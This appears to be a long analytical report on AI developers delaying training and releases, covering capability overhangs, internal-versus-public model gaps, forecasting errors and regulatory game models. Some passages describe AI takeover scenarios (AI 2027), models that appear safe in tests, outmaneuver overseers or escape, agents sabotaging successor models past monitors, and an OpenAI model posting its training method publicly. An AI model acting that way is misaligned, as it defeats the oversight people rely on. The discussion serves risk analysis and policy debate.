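Anthropic can't learn anything about the delayed model during this wait, because there is no model to test before pretraining. It can only use the time to prepare. Amodei said the aims were to guard the weights better and improve alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters. It was also moving more than 100 people, including some who build its models, to safety and security work.

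The argument for delaying the start of training is stronger for security than for alignment. A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, and nobody can get them back, so the protections need to be in place when training begins. Researchers could do much of the alignment work during pretraining, which takes weeks or months. Amodei would probably reply that the same employees can't do both.

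This delay is also cheaper than holding back a finished model because Anthropic has not yet spent the money for the training run. For the same reason, the company is under less of the pressure that Adner calls rational escalation. But Amodei said only that the company might extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. A test score or a list of required protections would have been harder to reinterpret in January.

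Six weeks is also short compared with the delay Amodei thinks would make a difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models are far more useful to study, and he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is a little over a tenth of a year, so it could have an effect on that scale only if it were the first of many such delays or persuaded other companies to slow down.

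#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new model in research on later models. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. Because the wait applies to internal use, it could slow development even if every public release stayed on schedule.

Amodei proposed a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for legislation that would apply to significantly more powerful models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, with Fable 5.1 in between, so releases were about 11 weeks apart on average. If new models become available to its researchers at a similar rate, a 14-day wait would cover less than a fifth of the time until the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of it, and the researchers would often be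 working with the previous model.

A two-week wait is long enough for a review like the one Mythos Preview went through in 24 hours, but shorter than the 25 days OpenAI needed to settle one question about Astra. If a problem appears only when a model does long, real tasks, as with the OpenAI model that posted its training method to a public contest, two weeks without such work may not reveal it. The wait would help most if the company used it for supervised trials of the same kind of work.

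If nothing else changes, the next model will arrive about six weeks late. The wait for it will be longer, but the gain in capability will be larger only if Anthropic's methods or computing resources improve enough during the delay. Moving more than 100 people away from building models tends to reduce that gain.

### Marketing, computing power and politics

Critics have offered less flattering explanations for these delays. One is that calling a model too dangerous to sell is a way to advertise it. Anthropic had commercial reasons to appear powerful and responsible. The Next Web notes that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, about a week before releasing Fable 5. It raised $81 billion when it listed on November 19, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Nolan reports that when Amodei announced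 the delay 11 days later, the shares rose about 7% as the market opened.

The rise in the share price is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors may have been reacting to rumors from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Still, nothing about the rise suggests that investors expected a six-week delay to cost the company much. If a delay costs a company little, it is poor evidence of how much the company would give up for safety.

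Mozilla's repairs and the outside checks of flaws, done by people who didn't work for Anthropic, show that the danger from Mythos Preview was not invented for marketing. The model could still be good publicity. Anthropic's partners included some of the largest potential customers for its products, so the limited release introduced them to the model as well as helping them defend their systems.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, but a delay by Anthropic alone gives its rivals six weeks to catch up. Karpf's objection therefore applies more to Amodei's proposals for the industry than to the November delay.

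Another explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone, though the evidence for this is indirect. Once partners had used their free credits, they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Axios reported that Fable 5's prices were double those of the Opus models. Mythos Preview therefore cost about five times as much as Opus. If the price reflected the cost of running it, a general release in April would have strained Anthropic's computing capacity. But scarcity can't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for selected partners in June, because Fable 5 used the same underlying model and was open to the public.

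Political pressure is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, the government was working out how to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI told the White House about the delay. In November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its listing, and a coalition of critics declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. CyberScoop adds that a backlash against AI had helped shape the midterm elections a few weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances outsiders can't see. He calls even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

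Protests, letters and official requests were so frequent in the second half of 2026 that any delay would have closely followed one of them, so timing alone is weak evidence that pressure caused it. Better evidence is whether a company changed its plans after a specific result. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, and at least narrowed its release of GPT-6 Astra. Amodei said that no incident prompted the November delay, so outsiders have no result to compare it with.

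### Delays that nobody announced

Outsiders know about these cases because a company announced them or a journalist found out. In the year to August 13, 2026, the five leading developers made 36 launches. Of the models from that period discussed here, Mythos Preview is the only one that a developer publicly withheld by choice. The companies might have quietly delayed the other launches or released each model as soon as it was ready. The same few case reports would exist either way, so we can't tell from them how common waiting is.

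Case reports can't show that waiting causes bursts. Testing that would require comparing models that developers held with similar models that they released immediately, and counting the jumps in capability after each. Looking only at famous delays leaves out the second group. Even within the first group, the results differ. The best publicly available capabilities hardly improved when Fable 5 came out, while OpenAI's customers got a double-sized step after the company shelved a version.

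Fable 5.2 made a five-point jump in November. Three weeks later, Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had recently delayed some model launches while it improved its filters. He named no models and gave no dates in the passage that CyberScoop quotes, so it is unclear from that passage whether Fable 5.2 was one of them. If it was, part of the jump may have come from the delay.

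## Capability overhangs and takeoff forecasts

A company that holds a model back builds up capability that the public can't yet use. This is one kind of capability overhang, meaning capability that exists or could quickly be obtained but isn't yet in use. Overhangs complicate forecasts of takeoff, the period when AI moves from roughly human-level to far greater capability, because most forecasters can test only public models.

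### Three sources of overhang

A release overhang is the set of finished models that a developer hasn't released. It disappears when the developer opens access to them.

An elicitation overhang consists of abilities that a released model has but nobody has drawn out. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games, using a harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and handles its answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness. Willison reported that it scored 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. The better result also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

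Further training can draw more capability out of a pretrained model. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after pretraining, but Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scored 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is more than a year and a half of progress at the trend for reasoning models of 14 points a year. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Whether this training drew out an existing ability or added a new one is partly a matter of definition.

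A hardware overhang is computing power that developers could use immediately if they found a better method or if a ban on training ended. It can grow even if developers release every model on the day they finish it.

Holding a model back can also add to the elicitation overhang, since outsiders can't discover new uses for a model they have never tried. It doesn't create a hardware overhang, because the developer can use its chips for the next model.

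### How far ahead the internal models are

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates unreleased models from models that a company uses for privileged work such as AI research, since a company can also use a public model for that work. Only unreleased models add to the internal-public gap. The known leads are hard to compare because each starts from a different event:

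| Model | Lead over the public | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 to 7 months | From internal availability, or the end of pretraining, to release |
| o1 | About 10 months | From the first signs of the project to release |
| Mythos Preview | At least 6 weeks | From internal availability to announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 33 days | From the first published results to release |
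| Two unreleased Anthropic models | About 3 weeks | A difference in test scores, converted into time |

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the six-month figure for GPT-4. Buck gives the seven-month figure and the one for o1 in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the figure for Mythos Preview.

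The last row comes from a graph of Anthropic's internal scores that METR published. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and inferred that they were other versions of the same pretrained models. Their scores differed from the public models' scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's rate of 29 points a year.

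By December 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. If that index rises at the same rate, the lead is nearly three months. But a single measurement is weak evidence of a trend, because the gap grows between releases and shrinks at each one. With 11 weeks between releases and progress of 14 points a year, the gap grows by about three points before each release.

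For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for testing. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. This comparison may understate the gap between internal and publicly available models, because Anthropic had documented Mythos Preview by then but had not released it to the public. Any of the companies could also have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

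*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, some of whom said that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources gave no scores, so their accounts don't show how much the gap had grown since the spring.

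#### Results from unreleased models

Unreleased models have also produced results that outsiders can check. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of Astra. The computing needed to find them would have cost a customer about $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's cheaper Sol model, so the public could have afforded to run the model but didn't have access to it.

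According to Retraction Watch (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Each result shows that a model with a certain ability existed by a certain date, but not how much better it was than the best public model. Measuring that would require giving both models the same problems. The gap could be small even when the results are impressive. OpenAI released Astra 33 days after publishing its August results, and at the trend rate, the index rises only 1.3 points in 33 days.

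#### Will the gap grow?

Buck expects competition to narrow the gap between internal and released models for now, because OpenAI can probably no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months. Buck also estimates that working inside an AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate includes knowledge of safety methods and company attitudes as well as capabilities, so it doesn't measure how far ahead the internal models are.

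In Buck's view, the direction could reverse if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put that company clearly ahead. The company would then have less reason to fear that a rival would release first, which would restore the value of waiting.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow by default. Every public release requires filters, user interfaces, legal work, agreements with cloud companies, and training in skills that the company's own research doesn't need, such as designing slides. This work slows the development of the next model. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less to gain from selling its current model. Even if the delay before release stays the same in months, faster progress widens the gap in capability.

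In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected companies to release them. One participant predicted that companies would keep their largest models internal and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' answers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* also warns that developers may never release some important systems.

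These expectations are about companies that are far ahead or can automate much of their research. So far, competition has kept most known leads to months. Buck and Patel could both be right if the gap narrows while the race is close and widens once one company is winning.

### How a wait distorts the trend

Suppose capability inside the leading company grows by 14 points a year. If the company holds every model for four months, its internal capability is always 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7, points ahead of what it has released. The public sees the same progress four months late. A forecaster who uses release dates will estimate the growth rate correctly but underestimate the company's current capability by about 4.7 points.

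If the wait changes, the forecaster gets the rate wrong too. Suppose it grows from two months to six over two years. During those 24 months, the public receives only 20 months of progress, or 23.3 points instead of 28. The measured rate is 11.7 points a year, which is 83% of the true rate. In general,

measured rate = true rate × (1 − increase in the wait ÷ length of the period)

When the company clears its backlog, the error reverses:

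| Change in the wait | Period | Gain inside the company | Gain in public | Measured yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always four months) | 24 months | 28.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 |
| Two months to six | 24 months | 28.0 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| Six months to two | 6 months | 7.0 | 11.7 | 23.3 |

Between the second and third rows, public progress appears to double in speed, although nobody inside the company is working any faster. If the company instead cuts the wait in a single release, the public sees a jump of 4.7 points.

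The errors matter most to forecasters trying to predict when AI will reach a dangerous level. Suppose that after two years of lengthening waits before release, the best public model scores 170 and the best internal one 177. A forecaster who extends the public trend will expect a score of 184 in 14.4 months, but the company will have it in six. Six months of that 8.4-month error come from the current wait, and the other 2.4 arise because the lengthening waits flattened the public trend.

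A growing wait before release can even hide an acceleration completely. If progress inside the company doubles to 28 points a year while the wait grows by six months each year, public scores still rise by 14 points a year. The gap between internal and public scores then widens by 14 points a year.

These figures assume a single company and a steady rate of progress. With several developers, a rival may release a comparable model first, as OpenAI did while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, so the best public models fall behind by less than any one company withholds. The conversion from months to points is also rough. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, or 24 points a year rather than 14. A four-month delay by the leading company could therefore hold back more than 4.7 points.

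### Forecasts that use public release dates

Much of the evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from release dates. Epoch AI usually measures acceleration using the models that beat all earlier releases. METR has used the same approach for its time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by the time those tasks take people. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024.

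Shorter waits before release could explain part of the acceleration. Suppose the typical wait fell steadily over two years from seven months, as with GPT-4, to one month. The public would have received 30 months of progress in 24 months, making the measured rate 25% too high. That is well short of the 90% acceleration, so most of it must have another cause, unless waits had been growing quickly before those two years.

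One possible explanation for the acceleration is the spread of a new method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by company and finds that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at each, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. If so, the second acceleration need not be evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

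A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look alike on the day of a release. If the jump came from releasing a backlog, growth then returns to its old rate, whereas faster development keeps the rate high. dprkay suggests that Anthropic's scores fit a combination of the two, with a large jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep from then on. There are too few models to distinguish this well from other patterns.

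Fable 5.2's five-point rise in November 2026 was about 2.5 points more than the earlier trend would have given. A company that had always waited four months to release a finished model, and then cut the wait to two, would have produced almost the same excess. The public score can rise above the old trend when the wait shortens because that trend lagged four months behind what the company had already built. But faster development would also explain the rise.

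#### OpenAI's pretraining data

A developer's own records can avoid some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

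Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that their chart uses release or evaluation dates and includes an internal model. Mixing the two kinds of date would exaggerate the recent speed, since a wait before release gives only the released models later dates. However, Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of their fitted line.

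Held-back releases can't plausibly explain a sevenfold change. By the formula above, OpenAI would have had to shorten its wait by 54 months over the nine months from February to November.

A backlog of research is a more believable explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a reader argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply that research and use computing power it already had. This would be a hardware overhang that wasn't caused by a ban or a delayed release. gw treats this account as the default explanation, not as established fact.

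Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which fits this account. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

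Even if the break is real, useful capability may not be growing seven times as fast. The loss excludes reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index and another capability measure show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use a longer answer to work through a problem.

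### Forecasts that model internal use

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, treats internal and public models separately. In it, the internal model Agent-4 fully automates AI research at the leading company in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. The public models are months behind, and only the company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress.

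In such a scenario, the timing of public releases is weak evidence of the speed of takeoff. If a company withholds a model only from customers, its research continues at full speed, or slightly faster if employees would otherwise have worked on the launch. Research slows when the company's own researchers can't use the model. Anthropic's 14-day trial delays access for its researchers, while its delay of Mythos Preview affected only the public.

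AI Futures Project's later forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), also predicts capability milestones rather than launches, including full automation of coding and AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Public release dates give only indirect evidence of how large that speedup is.

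A forecast of progress inside a company can still include the public release delay by accident. If its starting point comes from public test scores, every predicted date will be late by the length of that delay. METR's reviews of internal models should help, since METR plans to repeat them periodically instead of waiting for releases.

### The case against delaying public access

In June 2026, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview and the government had restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, AI Futures Notes published *Beware delaying public deployment*, by a writer from the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that such delays could do harm and tentatively concludes that a company shouldn't delay public access unless it also slows development and internal use.

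A company might use one model internally to build a more capable one, then release the new model, which might be able to seize control. The catastrophe would occur after the release, but the earlier model would already have shaped the new one's goals during internal research, so the release may be the wrong point to intervene. In *AI 2027*, humanity dies out in 2030, more than two years after people lose their last realistic chance to intervene.

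Stopping the release at the last moment would also be hard. A model this capable might appear safe in tests, outmaneuver the people who wanted to withhold it, or escape. Competition would add pressure to release it.

A larger gap between internal and released models gives the public less time to understand what AI can do, concentrates the most capable systems in a few hands, and deprives outside safety researchers of the best models to study. AI Futures Notes argues that giving access to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of public release. Buck adds that when research moves quickly, a two-month lag could make outsiders' work irrelevant, and the public might give its opinion only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

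OpenAI's case for gradual deployment supports part of this argument. Opening access in steps exposes failures while few people depend on the model. For example, internal use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed problems that its tests had missed. But the company learned this from its own staff, so the example supports gradual use more than early public release.

Another of Patel's objections to holding models back for internal use only is that a company that doesn't trust its monitors to catch a model helping a customer build a weapon shouldn't trust them to catch thousands of agents sabotaging the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same thing: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

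Patel goes too far in claiming that the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve before letting a model build its successor. A model that faithfully follows instructions can still be dangerous in public because some people will give it malicious ones. A company can screen its employees but not all its subscribers. The risk of misuse, unlike the fear that the model has goals of its own, can therefore justify withholding a model from the public even when internal use is acceptable.

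### Time for defenders

According to AI Futures Notes, delaying releases probably reduces misuse in the short term, but the effect over the next one to five years is unclear and the long-term effect is likely bad, because society learns about risks by living with successive models. It also discusses a strategy in which a company permanently keeps its public models well behind its best models, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This would be costly and require discipline. If the company ever abandoned the strategy, the public would face a large jump in capabilities with little preparation.

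How much a delay helps defenders depends on when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months. If open-weight developers train partly on the answers of released models, holding a closed model for two months may also delay the open-weight version by up to two months. If they work independently, the open-weight version will arrive on the same date, and the hold only affects who can use the closed model until then.

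Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. A head start is therefore worth more to defenders who can deliver fixes quickly, and the slow patching of open-source software after Project Glasswing suggests that many can't.

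The misuse argument for delay is strongest when a dangerous ability is new to the public and defenders can do something about it within months. AI Futures Notes judged that the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models was quite low, and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. But the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners found are a good reason for some delay even if a global catastrophe was unlikely, because ordinary break-ins are also costly and hard to undo.

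Another drawback of public access, plausibly the largest according to the post, is that rivals can use a released model in their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up AI development everywhere and shrinks the leader's advantage. A developer can block some of that work while keeping the model available for other uses, but it would have to distinguish frontier research from ordinary programming.

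A public delay might also be a first step toward slowing development itself. AI Futures Notes calls this plausible but argues that people who support delays for this reason should say so. Amodei's essay on regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard. If they are that slow, the extra months would help them, but only if they know what the unreleased models can do.

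### Do pauses create overhangs?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they expect a burst of progress when it ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this concern with a hypothetical five-year ban. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Capability would then jump toward the level it would have reached without the ban, giving society less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

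AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something outside the technology stopped progress, inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up. The graphs came from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while aircraft engines kept improving. Private buyers had little access to jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the old trend. Few people had spent much money on the record in the meantime. In a more valuable field, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made the rise more gradual.

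Progress in optical cables fits the shape of the graph better, but the pause had a different cause. One new generation needed three technical changes to work at the same time, while most had needed only one. Once engineers had all three, performance rose rapidly to its old trend. AI Impacts excluded this case because no outside event caused the pause, but it closely parallels gw's account of OpenAI, in which several delayed improvements arrived together.

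AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. A ban can drive away investors and skilled workers, who may not return quickly. It can also reduce demand for the input that was supposed to keep improving. For AI, that input is advanced chips, and AI developers are among the main buyers.

Weaker demand during a pause could greatly reduce the growth in computing power that a fixed budget buys. If the budget normally buys 40% more each year, it would buy 96% more after a two-year pause than at the start. If weaker demand cut the yearly improvement to 20%, it would buy 44% more.

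*Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues that a pause would also slow research, supporting infrastructure and recruitment, so developers would face these bottlenecks when they resumed and a sharp jump would be unlikely. According to the post, a jump would be less surprising if the pause suppressed only one input while everything else continued. The post also cites a hardware shortage as strong evidence against a jump. That inference is doubtful because a shortage means developers want more chips than they can get, and a pause might let supply catch up.

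A reader of AI Impacts' article raised a better objection to using other technologies as a guide. Many of them advance only as fast as people do research on them, so no potential for a sudden jump builds up while research is halted. The reader suggested that AI may instead depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier training stops. The historical search is therefore reassuring only to the extent that AI resembles the technologies in it.

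AI Impacts studied interruptions to development, in which investment and research may also slow, so its findings are no reason to worry less about finished models that companies hold back. When a developer withholds a model from the public, its researchers, investors and chip suppliers all carry on, and it can release the model at any time. If only one company delays training, the situation falls between these two cases. That company's progress may slow, but its rivals keep buying chips, so the chip supply keeps improving for everyone.

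## Rules on evaluation and release timing

Governments can delay an AI model at any step from training to public release. A rule that delays only the public release leaves the developer free to use the model in its own research, which widens the gap between internal and public capabilities. Rules can also restore the value of waiting by holding back every rival at once, or cause bursts of releases by clearing several models on the same day.

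### Four ways to slow a race

Qi uses the two-developer release game to compare four policies. A minimum standard bars a model from release until it reaches a set quality. A tax charges the developer for the harm that an unfinished model is expected to cause. A credible commitment is a promise by both developers not to release before a certain date, with a penalty for breaking it. A fixed waiting period starts when a developer announces that its model is finished.

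In the worked example, a model that lacks half its potential quality causes harm of 0.25, and one that lacks a tenth causes harm of 0.01. Welfare is the model's value to customers minus this harm, with later results discounted. Qi's welfare figures assume that both developers release together. Without a rule, however, the game's payoffs lead one developer to release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, so the last column applies the same welfare formula to the release dates that follow from the payoffs.

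| Policy | Release time, according to Qi | Welfare if both release then | Welfare at the dates the payoffs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait of 0.19 | 0.38, with quality frozen at 0.19 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Tax on harm | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Credible commitment | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The correction makes the unregulated race look much less harmful, because the second developer releases a nearly finished model. The tax still closes about 54% of the gap between no rule and the best standard.

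In this model, the standard and the commitment produce the highest welfare because neither developer has to fear that the other will release first. They also make both developers release at the same time, while the tax leaves the two releases well apart.

Qi concludes that any standard stricter than what developers would do anyway improves welfare, as long as it is no stricter than the best one. That is also doubtful when launches are staggered, because a weak standard can lead both developers to launch poor models at the same time. If the standard requires about 46% of potential quality, the second developer no longer gains by waiting, so both release as soon as they meet it, and welfare falls to about −0.13. The standard is better than no rule only if it requires more than about 52%.

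A commitment is hard to keep without a real penalty. A developer that releases just before the agreed date gets 70% of the market instead of 50%, which raises its profit by 40%. The tax, like the liability Tan proposes for countries, changes the developer's incentives without requiring the rival's cooperation.

A standard also needs someone to define and measure it. Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly missed its deadlines for technical AI standards, and that a standard nobody can define may work like a plain delay. The real options model also assumes that more development always makes a release safer. But better hacking skills make an AI system more dangerous, so a real standard would have to test the safeguards as well as the system's quality.

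### When a waiting period backfires

Qi claims that a mandatory wait lowers the quality of what the public gets. The argument assumes quality lock-in, meaning that a developer is not allowed to improve a model while regulators review it. Drug companies face a similar restriction. A developer that still wants to launch at time 0.38 after a wait of 0.19 must submit the model at 0.19, when it is less finished.

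The evaluation wait delays the leader and the follower equally, so it reduces the value of all their choices by the same proportion. In the equations, developers therefore have no reason to submit earlier to keep the old launch date. The first developer still submits at 0.38, and the public gets the same model 0.19 later.

Qi also claims that a wait would improve quality if developers could keep working during it. But under the same payoffs, they would announce earlier, keep improving the model, and release it when they had originally planned to. The wait would improve quality only if it was longer than the time they would otherwise have spent on development.

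Lock-in can still do harm in other ways. Under a 90-day rule, a developer that has to launch at a conference in May would have to submit its model in February, and couldn't use what it learns during the wait. In an extension where quality changes unpredictably, Qi finds that lock-in removes the option to respond. If repairing a flaw restarts the clock, a developer also has a reason to leave minor flaws unrepaired. A better rule would allow repairs and require new tests only for the parts they affect.

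Even a harmless wait widens the gap between a developer's internal and public capabilities. If capabilities improve by 14 index points a year, a 30-day wait holds back about 1.2 points and a 90-day wait about 3.5, unless the developer would have spent that time testing anyway.

### A head start for defenders

A waiting period treats all users alike. *The Oracle's Gambit* uses a three-player game to study who should get a model first. The lab moves first, deciding how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or give it to nobody. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws, each taking one action a week.

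The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new software to work out what the flaw was.

Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the model. A step with a probability of 0.25 takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out attacks copied from patches, gives these averages:

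| Model used | Weeks until the attacker is ready | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only the previous model, the patch ships a week and a half before the attacker is ready. This head start comes from the difference between the two models.

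The estimates in *The Oracle's Gambit* suggest that attackers gained the advantage because newer models improved most at writing attacks. The weekly chance of success at that step rose from 4% to 26%, while the chance of testing a patch successfully rose from 12% to 37%. The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but that list was just as long with GPT-4o, when the defender was ahead.

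In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but hardly changes the defender's losses, which go from 13.8 to 13.2, where 1 is the damage from exploiting one completely unpatched flaw for a week. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, losses fall to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. Withholding the model from both sides, like releasing it to both, gives the defender no head start.

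Nobody can measure these weekly probabilities directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from published test results. They took the speed of patching from industry data, in which the average repair took 63 days. They then varied the estimates at random and solved the game again for each variation. Giving defenders early access was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on which new model it was releasing.

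For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws and about 12 with one. These lengths are only illustrative because they depend on what each week of withholding costs the lab, and there is no public data on that cost. The researchers picked a value from the range in which an intermediate head start is best.

The game also leaves out rival labs. A head start ends when attackers get a comparable model from anyone, as happened soon after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The lab in the game counts the defender's losses as its own, which a company would do only if it cared about them or expected to pay for them. The game includes at most three software flaws, while the Glasswing partners had thousands and too few people to check them. Testing and writing patches were among the steps that most affected the results, so a rule that gives defenders early access may achieve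 little unless someone also pays for that work.

### The best pace when harm is permanent

Early access helps with harms that defenders can prevent, but other harms may become permanent before anyone recognises them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to have disastrous uses.

In their example, the new technology starts out as good as the old one but improves faster. There is a 20% chance that it will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. After a disaster, half of the sectors using the technology couldn't stop, and the damage in each would be one to five times the sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

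If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, their formula implies that no sector should adopt the new one for about 18 years. The least dangerous sectors should then start, with half of the economy using it by year 35 and all of the economy by about year 43. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

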